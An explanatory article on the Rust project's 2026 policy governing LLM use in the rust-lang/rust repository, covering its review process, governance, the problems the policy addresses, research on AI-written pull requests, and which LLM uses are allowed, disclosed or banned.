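# The Rust project's LLM policy for the rust-lang/rust repository

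## What is rust-lang/rust, and what did its teams decide?

Rust is a programming language for software that has to be fast and reliable. Its developers, many of them volunteers, build its compiler and standard library in rust-lang/rust, a repository on the code-hosting site GitHub. On 5 August 2026 the Rust project announced that five of the teams that work there had adopted a policy on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from text to generate text and code. Under the policy, contributors may use LLMs privately as much as they like. They may not post comments or documentation that an LLM wrote, and they may submit LLM-written code only under the conditions of a disclosed experiment.

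### What the repository holds

The rust-lang/rust repository contains Rust's compiler, standard library and documentation, according to the Rust Project's README. The compiler turns the text that a programmer writes into instructions a processor can run. The standard library supplies code that most programs need, such as text handling, lists and file access. The README also gives the main reasons for choosing Rust, including speed and a type system that catches many memory errors before a program runs.

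Every Rust program depends on this code (It's FOSS, *AI Can No Longer Rampage Through Rust's Code Repo*, news report, 10 August 2026). If the compiler mistranslates correct source code, the resulting program can be faulty. In July 2026 the Rust release team fixed an error of this kind in LLVM, the separate code generator that the compiler relies on (the name has nothing to do with LLMs). The error had been present since at least version 1.87, according to the team's *Announcing Rust 1.97.1* (Rust Blog, 2026). Version 1.87 came ten releases earlier, and Rust puts out a release every six weeks, so correct programs had been at risk for more than a year.

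Flaws in the standard library spread in the same way. One of the fixes in the Rust Blog's *Announcing Rust 1.99.1* (2026) was for programs that target UEFI, the firmware that starts most modern PCs. An optimisation had put calls to a missing function into the library's precompiled code, which broke every UEFI project that used the library. Work on unreleased features can also cause bugs in the stable compiler. In November the team withdrew a change to an experimental feature that users of the stable compiler cannot switch on. According to the Rust Blog's *Announcing Rust 1.100.1* (2026), the change had accidentally stopped the compiler from recognising some valid types in ordinary programs. These ordinary bugs are not evidence for or against LLMs, but they explain why the people who review changes to this repository are cautious.

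### How a change gets in

Anyone can propose a change by opening a pull request (PR), which a reviewer must approve before it becomes part of the repository. According to *my rust contributions in 2025*, by Jakub Beránek of the infrastructure team (kobzol, 2026), rust-lang/rust received 10,483 PRs in 2025, or about 29 a day. Many PRs are small. Beránek's own, for example, are mostly maintenance, such as repairs to the test machinery and updates to configuration files.

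*PR lifecycle*, in the project's handbook for compiler developers (the rustc-dev-guide, named after the compiler, rustc), describes what happens after a contributor fixes a bug in the compiler. When the contributor opens a PR, an automatic system builds the compiler with the change, runs the test suite and checks the code's style. A bot assigns a reviewer, though the contributor can ask for a different one. The reviewer reads the code and usually asks for changes, and a label on the PR shows whose turn it is to act. The process can be slow because most reviewers work on the compiler in their free time. A triage group regularly goes through the PRs that nobody has discussed for two weeks.

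A reviewer who approves a PR comments `@bors r+`. Bors is the project's merge bot, and nobody merges a PR by hand. It places the PR in a queue, runs all the tests on every platform that Rust supports, and merges it if they pass. Small changes that are unlikely to conflict can go through the queue in a batch, which the developers call a rollup. The infrastructure team reported in the Rust Blog's *Infrastructure Team 2025 Q4 Recap and Q1 2026 Plan* (2026) that a new version of bors, written in Rust, had replaced an older program, Homu.

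The merged fix appears in the next nightly compiler, an experimental build for people who want the newest code. It then goes into a beta version and later a stable release. If the fix repairs something a recent release broke, the developers can also copy it directly into the beta or stable version.

Some PRs need more than the standard tests, and for these the project runs two further services.

Crater tests a modified compiler on other people's code. Rust programmers share packages, called crates, through a public registry named crates.io. Crater compiles every crate in the registry and a few projects from GitHub, and can also run their tests. According to the rustc-dev-guide's *Crater* chapter, the wait is three to four days for a run that only checks whether the code compiles, and five to six for a fuller one. Package authors are sometimes notified of the results directly. In *My randline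 project is tested by Crater*, alexwlchan describes receiving a GitHub notice that a small project would stop working with a future version of Cargo, Rust's package manager. Crater builds only for Linux on one processor family, so it misses problems that appear only on Windows. It also can't test companies' private code, so reviewers still have to use their judgement when a run finds no problems.

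Perf measures the compiler's speed by timing two versions of it on a large collection of popular crates and reporting the difference. According to the Rust Project's *Performance testing* guide, perf runs automatically after every merge, and authorised team members can also start it on a PR that is still under review. A full result now takes about 40 minutes, half as long as before the infrastructure team added a second machine to run in parallel.

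Both services take their input from PRs, so a developer who only wants to know whether an idea would break other people's packages or slow the compiler down has to open a PR that nobody intends to merge. The LLM policy allows contributors to use LLM-written code in such a PR without disclosing it, as long as the PR is clearly marked as an experiment.

### Soundness

Many of the policy's strictest rules concern soundness, the guarantee that safe Rust code cannot cause undefined behaviour. Undefined behaviour is what a program does after breaking a rule that the compiler relies on. The program may crash, corrupt its own memory, or appear to work until an attacker finds the flaw.

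*Announcing Rust 1.99.0* (Rust Blog, 2026) includes an example function, `sum`, that accepts any number of arguments, reads two integers from them and adds them together. The compiler can't check that a caller passed two. If a caller passes only one, `sum` reads a second value that nobody supplied, and the behaviour is undefined. The function's author therefore has to mark it `unsafe`, and adds a comment saying that callers must pass at least two integers. Callers must also write `unsafe`, which makes them responsible for meeting that condition. Code without the keyword is safe Rust. If the language let the author leave the keyword off, calling `sum(1)` in safe code could corrupt memory, and `sum` would be unsound.

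Programmers who never write `unsafe` rely on the compiler and the standard library to uphold this guarantee. The compiler in version 1.98.0 sometimes broke it. Rust programs often use a table of addresses to look up at run time which version of a function to call, and in some circumstances the compiler left one of those addresses empty. The release team fixed the fault on 3 September 2026 and warned in the Rust Blog's *Announcing Rust 1.98.1* (2026) that it could crash a program or, worse, have arbitrary effects.

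Errors like this can survive extensive testing, since a program with undefined behaviour may still run correctly when tested. They can also start almost anywhere in the compiler. The Rust Project's *Agent instructions*, a file in the repository that gives directions to AI coding tools, lists soundness-sensitive areas, including type checking, borrow checking (the analysis that stops a program from using memory it has already given up) and machine code generation. Even a small fix for a crash can count as soundness-sensitive, depending on what the surrounding code controls.

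### Who decides

Teams govern the Rust project, and each makes the decisions in its own area, called its purview. The project has no single leader who could have settled the question of LLMs. The Rust Project's *Leadership Council* charter lists seven top-level teams: compiler, dev tools, infrastructure, language, library, moderation, and launching pad, which is a temporary home for groups without a parent team. Subteams do most of the detailed work.

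Teams make important decisions through a final comment period (FCP). A member proposes to accept something, and the other members tick their names to show that they have reviewed it and consent. Any member can instead file a concern, a formal objection that blocks the decision until it is resolved. Once all but two members have ticked their names and no concerns remain open, a final ten days for comment begin. Teams also have a lighter procedure, the major change proposal (MCP), which needs only a few approvals and no open concerns. The ratifying teams chose the MCP for later amendments to the LLM policy and required two approvals from each of those teams.

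The Leadership Council handles matters that affect the whole project. It replaced the earlier Core Team in June 2023, according to the Rust Blog's *Introducing the Rust Leadership Council* (2023). Each top-level team sends one representative. The Council's main job is to find work that no team owns and assign it to someone, and its charter says it should almost never decide against a team's wishes. It makes decisions by asking representatives whether they object to a proposal, rather than whether they agree with it. With seven representatives, five must consent and none may object. The charter deliberately includes no compulsory way to break a deadlock.

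The Council cannot abolish the moderation team, which looks after the project's code of conduct, and cannot change the team's purview without its agreement. This matters because the LLM policy is formally a moderation policy, and moderators handle the cases reviewers pass on to them.

Under procedures like these, one determined objector can delay a proposal for a long time, so proposals usually pass only in a form that nobody feels obliged to block. This left little room for agreement on LLMs, because some members of the project find the tools valuable, while others think the harm to society and the climate is so severe that no use is acceptable. Nelson (2026), in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*, explains that the teams chose neither a complete ban nor free use because the project operates by consensus and has no "benevolent dictator" to impose either.

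### The decision of 5 August 2026

Jynn Nelson wrote the announcement and the original text of the policy. Nelson proposed the policy on 17 April 2026 under the user name jyn514, in *Add an LLM policy for rust-lang/rust* (jyn514, 2026), a PR on rust-forge, the repository for the project's internal handbook. Approval took until the summer.

Five teams ratified the policy, and it binds their subteams too:

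- compiler
- libs, which looks after the standard library
- types, which works on the rules of the type system
- rustdoc, which maintains the tool that builds documentation pages from source code
- bootstrap, which maintains the build system for rust-lang/rust

The Rust Project's *LLM Usage Policy* includes a short summary of what LLMs are and aren't good for: "answer questions, analyze, distill, refine, check, suggest, review. But not to create."

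Nelson added that the five teams were setting rules only for their own work, so the rest of the project isn't bound by them. The teams also weren't declaring Rust's official position on LLMs, because that is one of the Council's duties. The language team has not ratified the policy, so its proposals fall outside the rules even when its members post them in rust-lang/rust. Other repositories make their own choice. Clippy, a tool that points out likely mistakes in Rust code, has adopted the same rules, according to its *LLM Usage* page. A project-wide policy may still come. By late November 2026, the Rust Project's *Leadership council* page listed an LLM policy team chosen by the Council. Under the August text, a policy from a project-wide body like this would take precedence over the five teams' rules.

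Some press coverage called the decision a ban. It's FOSS wrote that the project had "banned LLM use", although it described in the same article the narrow experiment under which the project can accept LLM-written code. Linuxiac more accurately wrote in *Rust Adopts Official Policy for AI-Generated Contributions* that AI-generated code "is not banned completely".

The policy comes close to banning LLM-created prose, but it allows some LLM-created code. Contributors may not post comments, documentation or compiler error messages that an LLM originally created, apart from trivial edits, disclosed machine translation and clearly marked quotations in comments. They can submit LLM-created code if they disclose the LLM's part, have found a willing reviewer beforehand, and meet strict conditions on risk, quality, testing and review. The teams also decided to pause merges of LLM-created PRs if these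 make up more than half of the PRs merged in a six-week window.

Contributors see the distinction when they open a pull request. The *pull request template*, the form that GitHub shows them, has one box for people who did not use an LLM to create the change and another for people who did and have explained how. A note below the boxes says that the project does not ban contributions made with an LLM, but holds them to a higher standard of review and correctness than other work.

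## What problems was the policy written to solve?

In the August announcement, Nelson blames LLMs for three problems. Contributors could submit polished PRs that they didn't understand. Reviewers who already had too much to read got even more code to review. And some contributors answered reviewers' questions by pasting in whatever an LLM replied.

Nelson considers some uses of LLMs respectful of the community. For example, people had used them to translate their messages into English, to find confusing error messages that a beginner might run into, and to check whether a design proposal had overlooked some other part of the language.

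### Polish without understanding

A reviewer who gets a PR from a stranger has to guess how much attention it deserves. The quality of the PR used to be a fair guide, because anyone who submitted tidy, tested and well-explained compiler code had almost certainly spent hours on it and learned something about the compiler.

Several of Rust's habits developed from that assumption. According to Nelson, reviewers are reluctant to close a PR because it represents somebody's hard work. They let a PR change an existing design if new facts come up during writing or review. They also take a PR as a sign that its author wants to join the project, so they mentor that person for the sake of later PRs. Mentoring is always a gamble, since explaining a fix to a newcomer can take longer than writing it. The time is well spent if the newcomer learns from it and comes back.

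With an LLM, a contributor can produce a polished pull request without spending hours on it. The author may not understand the code or plan to contribute again, and if an autonomous agent opened the pull request, there is nobody to mentor. Reviewers who mentor as patiently as before then waste their effort, but if they become less patient, they will be colder towards newcomers who did the work themselves.

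Good work can suffer from the same suspicion. In March 2026 a project member published a blog post in which readers could detect an LLM's style. Jane Lusby (yaahc on GitHub) discussed the case in a comment on *Add be present contribution policy*, a project-wide policy proposed by traviscross (2026). Lusby wrote that the post's author and several colleagues had put many hours into it and the work behind it, but more than a few readers assumed it was "slop", the usual word for careless LLM output, and avoided it. Lusby couldn't fault them. Slop takes far less effort to make than to identify, so readers protect themselves with a quick guess.

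Another commenter on the traviscross proposal described a less clear-cut problem. They had met contributors who used an LLM to understand the code, picked up a strange idea, and then wrote something unrelated to the original goal. These contributors had checked their work and could explain it. The August policy would not prevent this, because it allows people to learn from an LLM in private.

### More code for the same reviewers

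Reviewers are scarce, and the project can't train new ones quickly. *Code review in the rust compiler* (nnethercote, 2024) reports that 43 people could approve changes to the compiler in March 2024, made up of 15 members of the compiler team and 28 regular contributors. Each of them was allowed to approve any compiler PR, but in practice they kept to the parts they knew. The team invited new people only after they had worked productively for a long time. In an undated plan for a separate group of compiler reviewers, the Rust Project aimed for substantial feedback within about ten days and admitted that the team could not guarantee a review within a few days.

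At the time of the announcement, rust-lang/rust had 1,281 open PRs, a little over six weeks' worth of new PRs at the 2025 rate. The queue is long, but its length alone is weak evidence of LLMs' effect. Nelson gives no earlier count for comparison and does not separate LLM-written PRs from the rest. GitHub's total also includes drafts and PRs that are waiting for their authors. Nelson also says that Rust has long had more people who want to write code than people willing to review it.

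The argument about LLMs rests on what reviewers do. They catch bugs, but Nelson writes that a great deal of their work is deciding whether a change is a good idea. For example, a contributor who wants to add a public command-line flag needs the whole compiler team to sign off, according to the Rust Project's *Proposal*, a compiler-team document about burdensome PRs. An LLM might write the code for the flag in a minute, but the team still has to decide whether Rust should have it, and somebody will have to maintain it for years.

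A contributor who submits ten LLM-generated PRs is asking reviewers for ten decisions. Nelson thinks most of these contributors believe they are helping. But reviewers care less about the code than about whether the contributor understands it and has thought about how it will change later.

The August policy calls the worst cases "extractive" and recommends closing such PRs. A contribution is extractive if reviewing it takes far more time than its author put in. Jakub Beránek had argued for the term, which he borrowed from the LLVM project, in the discussion of the traviscross proposal. He preferred it to the proposal's original wording, "low-effort", because a typo fix takes little effort but does no harm when a reviewer can check it at a glance. traviscross wasn't convinced, because "extractive" suggests that somebody gains, and people who send in useless PRs are mostly wasting their own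 time too.

Some people in the project think instead that LLMs can reduce maintainers' workload. In the Rust Project's collection of members' views on AI, one contributor argues that careful use of LLMs can do this while raising standards, and wants companies to give project members much more generous access. That could well speed up the search for bugs, but it would help less with deciding whether a change is wanted, which Nelson says takes much of the time.

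### Questions that only a machine answers

When a reviewer asks why an author chose a particular approach, the answer explains the code and shows whether the author could fix it if it broke. If the author replies with an LLM's answer, the reviewer gets an explanation at best, and still doesn't know whether the author could fix the code.

Jieyou Xu of the compiler team has complained more strongly than anyone about contributors who relay messages between the reviewer and an LLM. In the views collected by the Rust Project, Xu calls this "the top contributing factor to potential burn outs for me". Nelson argues that reviewers who want an LLM's opinion could ask for it themselves. Pasted replies also damage trust, because reviewers start to wonder whether the author cares, or is even a person.

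Bug reports cause similar trouble. According to another part of the Rust Project collection, Xu despises long reports that leave out what a maintainer needs to reproduce the bug. Some reports include an incorrect analysis, which the people sorting them still have to read in case it contains something real. One maintainer told a reporter who had openly used an LLM that key information was missing, and found the reporter "rather hostile".

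### The rules before August 2026

The project already had two sets of rules that covered some of this.

By July 2025, Xu, under the user name jieyouxu, had proposed a policy in *Policy*. Compiler reviewers could cite it when they turned down a pull request (PR), instead of defending the decision at length. The resulting text covers burdensome PRs from any source, although the discussion thread was called "Reject low-effort AI-generated PRs". The Rust Project lists warning signs: needlessly long descriptions, code that contradicts itself or has nothing to do with its stated purpose, and a clear misunderstanding of the code being changed. The Rust Project's *Proposal*, a working draft, lets reviewers ask the author to rework the PR, shorten the description themselves, or close the PR.

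The team was wary of singling out LLMs, as the headings of the objections it settled along the way show. One objection was that the message should not discourage people from using AI tools as an aid. Another was that the team should drop a disclosure requirement. The next draft had no such requirement, so reviewers had to guess whether an LLM had been involved.

The other set of rules was the moderation team's spam policy, part of which covers fully or partly automated contributions. Under a stopgap measure in rust-lang/rust, maintainers quickly rejected slop and banned repeat offenders. A proposal to extend this measure to every repository in the organisation, made in the Rust Project's repository for project-wide decisions, called it popular and effective.

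Nelson is much less happy with how things stood and calls the period a "wild west". There were dozens of LLM-written PRs and no rules on disclosure. Newcomers tried to add risky optimisations to MIR, the compiler's intermediate form of a program, in their first PR. Others wrote "Verification: git diff --check" in their descriptions as if that verified their changes, but the command only looks for stray spaces and leftover merge markers and doesn't run any tests.

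The two accounts can be reconciled, because a rule against spam works well on obvious rubbish but helps much less with a neat first PR that makes a dangerous change. One moderator might close that PR and another might let the review go ahead. Nelson writes that, in practice, anything was allowed unless it was "obviously horrible", and enforcement was inconsistent.

Both texts were on GitHub, where a determined newcomer could have found them, so Nelson's claim that the rules "were not published anywhere" is a little too strong. But contributors couldn't see the working practices that had developed around the rules, including dedicated channels and moderators' notes. People had their PRs closed for reasons they did not understand, in a project that aims to be open and welcoming.

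### How big was the problem?

The proposal of 17 April cited a "deluge" of low-effort PRs written mainly by LLMs as one of its reasons (jyn514). In mid-May, compiler team member petrochenkov, who had to vote on the proposal, commented on it that the number of such contributions was "not actually large at the moment" and that reviewers could use their own judgement to deal with them case by case. But petrochenkov approved the policy anyway, and would have accepted almost any version that didn't force people to review slop or forbid them to use LLMs even in their free time.

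The best available count supports petrochenkov's claim about volume. Niko Matsakis, a project member who does little compiler reviewing, went through the records and reported in the discussion of the traviscross proposal on 27 March 2026 that moderators were acting on about two to four PRs a week. Since rust-lang/rust received about 200 PRs a week in 2025, that would be one or two in every hundred.

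The count is low for two reasons. Matsakis pointed out that it covers only part of the problem and leaves out bug reports, for example. It also misses LLM-written PRs that nobody noticed or reported, and authors didn't have to disclose them at the time. According to the Rust Project collection, members of the moderation team felt that the volume was accelerating, but they offered no evidence beyond that impression.

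The number of PRs is also a poor measure of the work. In the same discussion, project member apiraino listed the work behind each case: sorting good contributions from bad, internal discussions, emails appealing decisions, and exchanges with GitHub. Matsakis agreed that the problem was real and a source of burnout, but thought it was probably a smaller share of all activity than it felt. The frustration was out of proportion to the numbers, partly because many members also have ethical objections to LLMs. traviscross had expected a higher count, and compared the problem to an unrelenting drip.

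Matsakis also suggested that maintainers were adding to their own load by putting some unnecessary effort into "sniffing out" LLMs, and that a disclosure rule might remove the guesswork. Another participant, oli-obk, proposed that contributors disclose their use of an LLM and find a willing reviewer before they start. The August policy includes versions of both ideas.

The remaining suggestion, from petrochenkov, was to handle each case as it comes. In the proposal, jyn514 grants that having no policy would avoid banning legitimate uses, would not seem to endorse LLMs, and would save everyone a great deal of time. But jyn514 argues that distrust within the project would grow, review outcomes would depend even more on who the reviewer was, and people who wanted to use an LLM responsibly would have no guidance.

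Inconsistent moderation is a better argument for the policy than the deluge. Two to four cases a week is few enough for moderators to judge individually, as they were already doing, but they judged them differently, and contributors could not find out in advance what would be acceptable. A written rule fixes both problems regardless of the number of cases.

### Studies of AI-written PRs elsewhere

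*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Hao Li, Haoxiang Zhang and Ahmed Hassan, 2025) covers AI-written PRs in other projects on a much larger scale. It introduced AIDev, a dataset of more than 456,000 PRs that five coding agents produced across 61,000 GitHub repositories. Coding agents are programs that can write a change and open a PR largely on their own. The agents were often faster than people, but projects accepted a smaller share of their PRs. One developer submitted as many PRs in three days as in the previous three years. If many contributors to rust-lang/rust did that, its reviewers would be unable to keep up.

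A smaller study, *On the Use of Agentic Coding* by Miku Watanabe, Hao Li, Yutaro Kashiwa and colleagues (2025), had more encouraging results. It examined 567 PRs that developers had made with the agent Claude Code in 157 open-source projects. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them, and a little over half of the merged PRs needed no further changes. The developers often used the agent for tidying up code, documentation and tests. A project that merges such a high share of these PRs is clearly not overwhelmed by bad ones, though the acceptance rate doesn't measure how long the reviews took.

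*Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) comes closer to measuring the load on reviewers. It draws on more than 33,000 PRs from AIDev. About 28% of them, mostly narrow, automated jobs, were merged within a minute, which is hardly enough time for anyone to read them. The others went through rounds of review, and the agents often stalled or abandoned the work after receiving feedback. Nelson describes a similar problem, in which a reviewer spends time on a PR and then finds nobody to carry it forward.

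None of these findings applies directly to Rust. Many repositories in AIDev lack anything like a compiler's review process, and the agents in the 2025 data are much less capable than those contributors were using by August 2026. Newer agents may write better code, which would raise acceptance rates without helping a team decide whether it wants the change. The dataset also covers only PRs that researchers could trace to an agent, so it misses people who paste LLM output into a PR without disclosing it. The three studies did not measure how common it is for PR authors to paste a reviewer's questions into an LLM, and the evidence for that is still accounts from maintainers like Xu.

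## What may a contributor do with an LLM, and what is banned?

The Rust Project's policy allows some uses of LLMs without disclosure, allows others only if contributors disclose the LLM's part, and bans others entirely. Nelson gives two rules that explain most of these decisions: nobody except the author has to read LLM output, and nobody has to use an LLM to contribute. The first rule responds to the complaints about pasted replies. The second protects people who refuse to use LLMs or can't pay for them, since the teams did not want contributing to become "pay-to-play".

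LLM-created code intended for merging must meet the conditions of the experiment. Most of the other rules concern prose, reviews and private work.

### Uses that nobody else sees

Contributors may use an LLM however they like, without disclosure, as long as nobody else sees the output. They can ask it how an unfamiliar part of the compiler works, have it summarise a long discussion, let it check their code or prose before they post it, or use it to write tools for themselves.

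The permission ends when the contributor posts the output, so a contributor may read an LLM's summary of a thread but may not post it as a comment. In the discussion of jyn514's proposal on 14 May 2026, language team member Travis Cross (traviscross) pointed out that the wording of this rule could seem to forbid posting a summary anywhere, even in another team's workspace. Cross suggested adding "on `rust-lang/rust`". The final text doesn't include that phrase, but the policy covers only that repository, so it should not affect summaries posted elsewhere.

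Participants also disagreed about contributors who ask an LLM for several solutions to an issue, study them, and then write their own from scratch. An earlier draft required disclosure. Cross called this an overreach, because nobody else would ever see the generated solutions and the contributor might have read them months before writing anything. The project also doesn't ask people which books or papers they have learned from. Another participant compared the practice to reading a friend's homework before doing your own, and mentioned reverse engineers who refuse to look at leaked source code because seeing it would taint their own version.

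Cross answered that the uses already on the free list carry the same risk. An LLM can explain the codebase wrongly, for example, or talk an author out of a correct answer during a private review. Nelson agreed and moved the practice to the free list. Cross's consistency argument is good, but the homework comparison is also partly right, because someone who has just read a complete solution may reproduce its structure without meaning to, and a reviewer cannot tell.

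The free list also includes experimental public PRs that nobody is meant to review, such as those opened for a crater or perf run. Cross proposed this exception too, for language research and for testing new editions (the optional sets of language changes that Rust releases every few years). One participant objected that such runs take a lot of machine time, and that code should be fit to merge before anyone starts one. A project member replied that a trusted member has to approve each run anyway, and that people legitimately use throwaway PRs to gather statistics about existing Rust packages or to test the project's own bots.

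The author must clearly mark the PR as an experiment. It is enough to use a label, a title containing `[PERF]`, or the comment `r? ghost`, which assigns the PR to a placeholder account instead of a reviewer. The policy strongly recommends disclosing LLM use so that anyone who later picks up an abandoned draft knows where the code came from. Disclosure is required only once the PR is no longer marked as an experiment, though some members wanted to require it from the start.

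### What people must write themselves

Contributors may not use a personal account to post comments that an LLM originally wrote, even if they have edited them. The ban also covers issue text, PR descriptions, and voice or video content that an LLM scripted.

Contributors may still quote an LLM if they clearly mark the quotation and the rest of the comment makes sense without it. On 13 May, project member Manishearth filed a concern that a ban on attaching vetted AI-generated reports would hinder security work, but withdrew it the same day because the quotation rule allowed such reports as supplementary material. Manishearth also saw a small chance that models such as Anthropic's Mythos would one day produce many minor security issues and that the library team would need LLMs to fix them quickly. Manishearth wrote that the team could request an exemption in that case.

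People must also write the documentation. This includes doc-comments (the source code comments from which rustdoc builds its pages) and any ordinary comment that runs to several paragraphs. Contributors can't use LLM-written text for these even if it is accurate and well written. The policy's general reasons apply here too, namely that many people find LLM-written text deeply unpleasant to read and that the teams want to keep a shared understanding of the code. jyn514 admits in the proposal that the rules ban some valid uses, but defends this as a trade-off for a policy that people can understand and moderators can apply.

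Safety comments are on the same list. A safety comment explains why a piece of `unsafe` code is correct, or what callers have to guarantee, as in the `sum` example. The policy gives no separate reason for including them, but a wrong safety comment that sounds plausible could persuade a reviewer that dangerous code is fine.

Compiler diagnostics are the messages that tell programmers what is wrong with their code. Under the experiment's conditions, an LLM may help with the code that detects a mistake and decides when to report it, but a person has to write the message.

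The project's handbook for compiler developers adds two requirements that the policy doesn't list. According to the Rust Project's *Writing LLM-created code*, contributors must write their own commit messages (the short descriptions stored with each change) and their own disclosures. They may ask an LLM to check a disclosure in private, but not to draft or reword it. Under the policy, the handbook is technical guidance, so a moderator would have to rely on the spirit of the policy to take action over an LLM-written commit message.

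### Processes and reviews that depend on an LLM

Two of the bans apply to teams as well as to individual contributors. Teams may not write a policy or process that only someone with an LLM can carry out. The policy gives the example of AGENTS.md, the usual name for a file of instructions to AI coding tools. If only that file explains where the tests are, a contributor without an LLM is at a disadvantage. Teams must write the explanation for people first, and AGENTS.md may summarise it but not add anything new.

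No one may treat an LLM's review as sufficient grounds to merge or reject a change. Teams may still merge some code without any review, or require a review from at least one person, but an LLM doesn't count as that person. Authors also have to review their own code before they post it and after every change, even if an LLM has already checked it.

One member suggested in April that the teams prohibit LLM reviews. Nelson wanted to keep them as a low-risk way to find out whether they catch real problems.

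### Uses that need a disclosure

Reviewers and moderators judge the remaining uses case by case, and contributors must always disclose the LLM's role. Newcomers can expect closer scrutiny than established contributors because they haven't yet earned their reviewers' trust.

The policy is most lenient about machine translation. People may post an English translation of a message they wrote in their own language, but the policy discourages posting the translation alone. A translation can introduce misunderstandings, and other speakers of the language can't offer a better one without the original. Posting both versions is always acceptable, as long as the contributor discloses the translation. Nelson also welcomes messages in any language and doesn't require an English version.

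Contributors may also use an LLM for trivial changes, meaning those that could hardly be written any other way, such as typo fixes. jyn514 considered removing this exception to simplify the rules, but people who wanted to comply would then have had to throw away their PR, rewrite it from scratch, or tell "white lies" about the LLM.

In *Rust-lang/rust LLM policy*, the official discussion thread after adoption, a programmer with repetitive strain injury asked about editors that use an LLM to complete a line of code, which saves keystrokes. One participant replied that such completions are usually trivial under the policy, so they are allowed if disclosed, but thought the disclosure requirement "probably overboard" and was open to relaxing it. Another pointed out that GitHub Copilot sometimes completes whole blocks of code, so its completions aren't always insignificant.

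People may use an LLM to find bugs if they verify each bug themselves. The policy refers them to the project's existing guidelines for fuzzers, programs that feed generated input to software to make it fail. Like a fuzzer, an LLM can produce reports much faster than maintainers can read them, so the reporter must check them. Nelson adds that reporters must disclose whether they used an LLM to find or report an issue, and must mark which parts of the report it wrote.

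A good disclosure explains what the LLM was used for. According to the Rust Project's guide for authors, reviewers don't care which model somebody used, but they do care whether the LLM came up with the idea or only implemented it. In one of the guide's good examples, the contributor wrote three commits by hand and had an LLM review them. The LLM flagged a field that was no longer in use, and the contributor removed it by hand. The policy doesn't require contributors to disclose a private review like this one. The bad examples are lines that coding tools add automatically, such as one naming a version of Claude as co-author. These lines identify the model but don't explain what it did.

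### Review bots

A review bot is a program that reads a PR and posts comments on it. In April, the reviewer kennytm asked why the repository should regulate review bots when it used none. The moderator apiraino explained that people were asking Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, to review PRs without the maintainers' consent, and that GitHub had no setting to prevent this in a single repository.

The policy requires a maintainer to approve a bot before it posts anything, and the moderators will ban bots that post without approval. A bot needs approval only once, not for each review. It also needs its own GitHub account, clearly marked as an LLM. A person who posts an LLM's review from a personal account must quote it and add their own interpretation.

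Individual users must also be able to block the bot. Some GitHub apps post comments that look like a user's but can't be blocked, so the policy bans those apps. Blocking matters because the final policy lets a bot review a PR without the author's consent. One commenter on the proposal, Be-ing, wanted the author and reviewer to agree beforehand, and said that an uninvited LLM review would permanently discourage them from contributing. Another, kennytm, thought a maintainer's approval was enough because the project would announce such a decision publicly.

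A bot's comments aren't binding, so the author can ignore them until a human reviewer endorses them. Reviewers who endorse a comment are responsible for their own analysis and can't treat the comment like a failed automatic test. An earlier draft included a sentence that let reviewers demand an answer to every bot comment, even if the answer was only that the bot was wrong. Be-ing objected that whoever runs the bot should sort out its mistakes, and the final policy omits that sentence.

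The handbook recommends using the LLM less where possible. The Rust Project's *Reviewing with LLMs* advises reviewers to prefer a linter, a tool that checks code against fixed rules, if one can do the job. Suppose the developers want everyone to start external programs through a function they wrote. A reviewer could ask an LLM to search every PR for violations, but configuring the linter Clippy once to reject code that bypasses the function takes less work, and people who don't use LLMs can run the same check. The guide also warns that LLMs sometimes favour LLM-written output, especially from the same model, so the model that wrote a change should not be its only reviewer.

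### Uses the policy does not list

Contributors who have some other use in mind should talk to people about it and consider who will see the output and whose decisions it will influence. Personal use is probably fine, but showing LLM output to people who didn't ask for it probably isn't. Anyone who bases a decision on LLM output must disclose this if the decision affects others. For example, a maintainer who asks an LLM which old issues to close and then closes them should disclose it, even if nobody else reads the LLM's answer, because the decision affects the people who reported those issues.

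Under an earlier, harsher version, any use was probably banned if it involved creating something or showing LLM output to another person. Cross remarked on 14 May that this now read as much starker than the rest of the policy.

The test's first difficult case was speech-to-text software. The programmer with the strain injury asked whether they could dictate text and let an LLM correct misheard words. Taken literally, the test counts against this, because other people will read words that an LLM produced. Someone replied in the official thread that dictation should be allowed, even without disclosure. Another participant distinguished a program that transcribes what someone said from one that works out what they probably meant. That distinction seems right, but it depends on who chose the words, which the test doesn't mention.

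### Six cases

| Case | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A contributor has an LLM summarise a long thread | Allowed if kept private; banned if posted as the contributor's comment | Posting it gives other people LLM text to read that they didn't ask for |
| A bug report quotes LLM output | Allowed with disclosure | The reporter has verified the bug, marked the quotation and written a report that makes sense without it |
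| A contributor posts a machine-translated comment | Allowed with disclosure, but discouraged without the original | The ideas are the contributor's own, but the translation may contain errors |
| An LLM writes a doc-comment, which a person then edits | Banned | Documentation must come from a person, and editing doesn't change where the text came from |
| A contributor opens a PR with generated code only to run crater | Allowed; disclosure recommended | Nobody has to review it, as long as it is clearly marked as an experiment |
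| A reviewer passes on a flaw that an LLM found | Allowed with disclosure | The reviewer has verified the flaw, and the PR's author has to deal with it |

Cross complained about the last of these. Cross routinely prepares for language team meetings by running models over the list of items awaiting discussion. The models reliably flag small violations of the team's conventions, most of which Cross would have noticed anyway. The team may go through 25 items in 150 minutes, and Cross writes review comments during the meeting. Under the rule, even a request to make a name plural would need a note that an LLM helped find the flaw.

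Cross suggested requiring disclosure only when reviewers weren't certain about the flaw, or letting reviewers declare once that all their comments might be LLM-assisted. Cross would even have accepted a bot that posted "scarlet letters" after each comment. Another participant rejected a blanket declaration because the policy was partly meant to prevent complacency. They proposed that Cross keep the LLM's findings in a separate document, disclose the LLM's role at the top, and link each comment to the relevant entry. A disclosure would still count if readers had to click a link to see it.

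The link saves some typing, but somebody still has to prepare the document and find the right entry during a six-minute discussion. The final policy also helps Cross by exempting the names of lints (the compiler's optional warnings) and letting the language team make its own rules. Compiler reviewers who work the way Cross does must still disclose the LLM's role, even when they would have found the flaw without it.

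## When does code or text count as made by an LLM?

The bans on LLM-written comments and documentation and the conditions of the experiment both depend on the phrase "originally created by an LLM". The Rust Project uses this phrase for any text that an LLM generated, even if a person edited it afterwards. A doc-comment drafted by an LLM is therefore banned even if a contributor reworks every sentence, but the same comment would be allowed if the contributor had written it without an LLM.

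### Why editing makes no difference

The policy's stated reason is that the first draft sets the style, which is very hard to change afterwards. That is often true, but the rule makes no exception for editors who do change it. The argument also applies better to prose than to code, since automatic checks already enforce much of the code's style.

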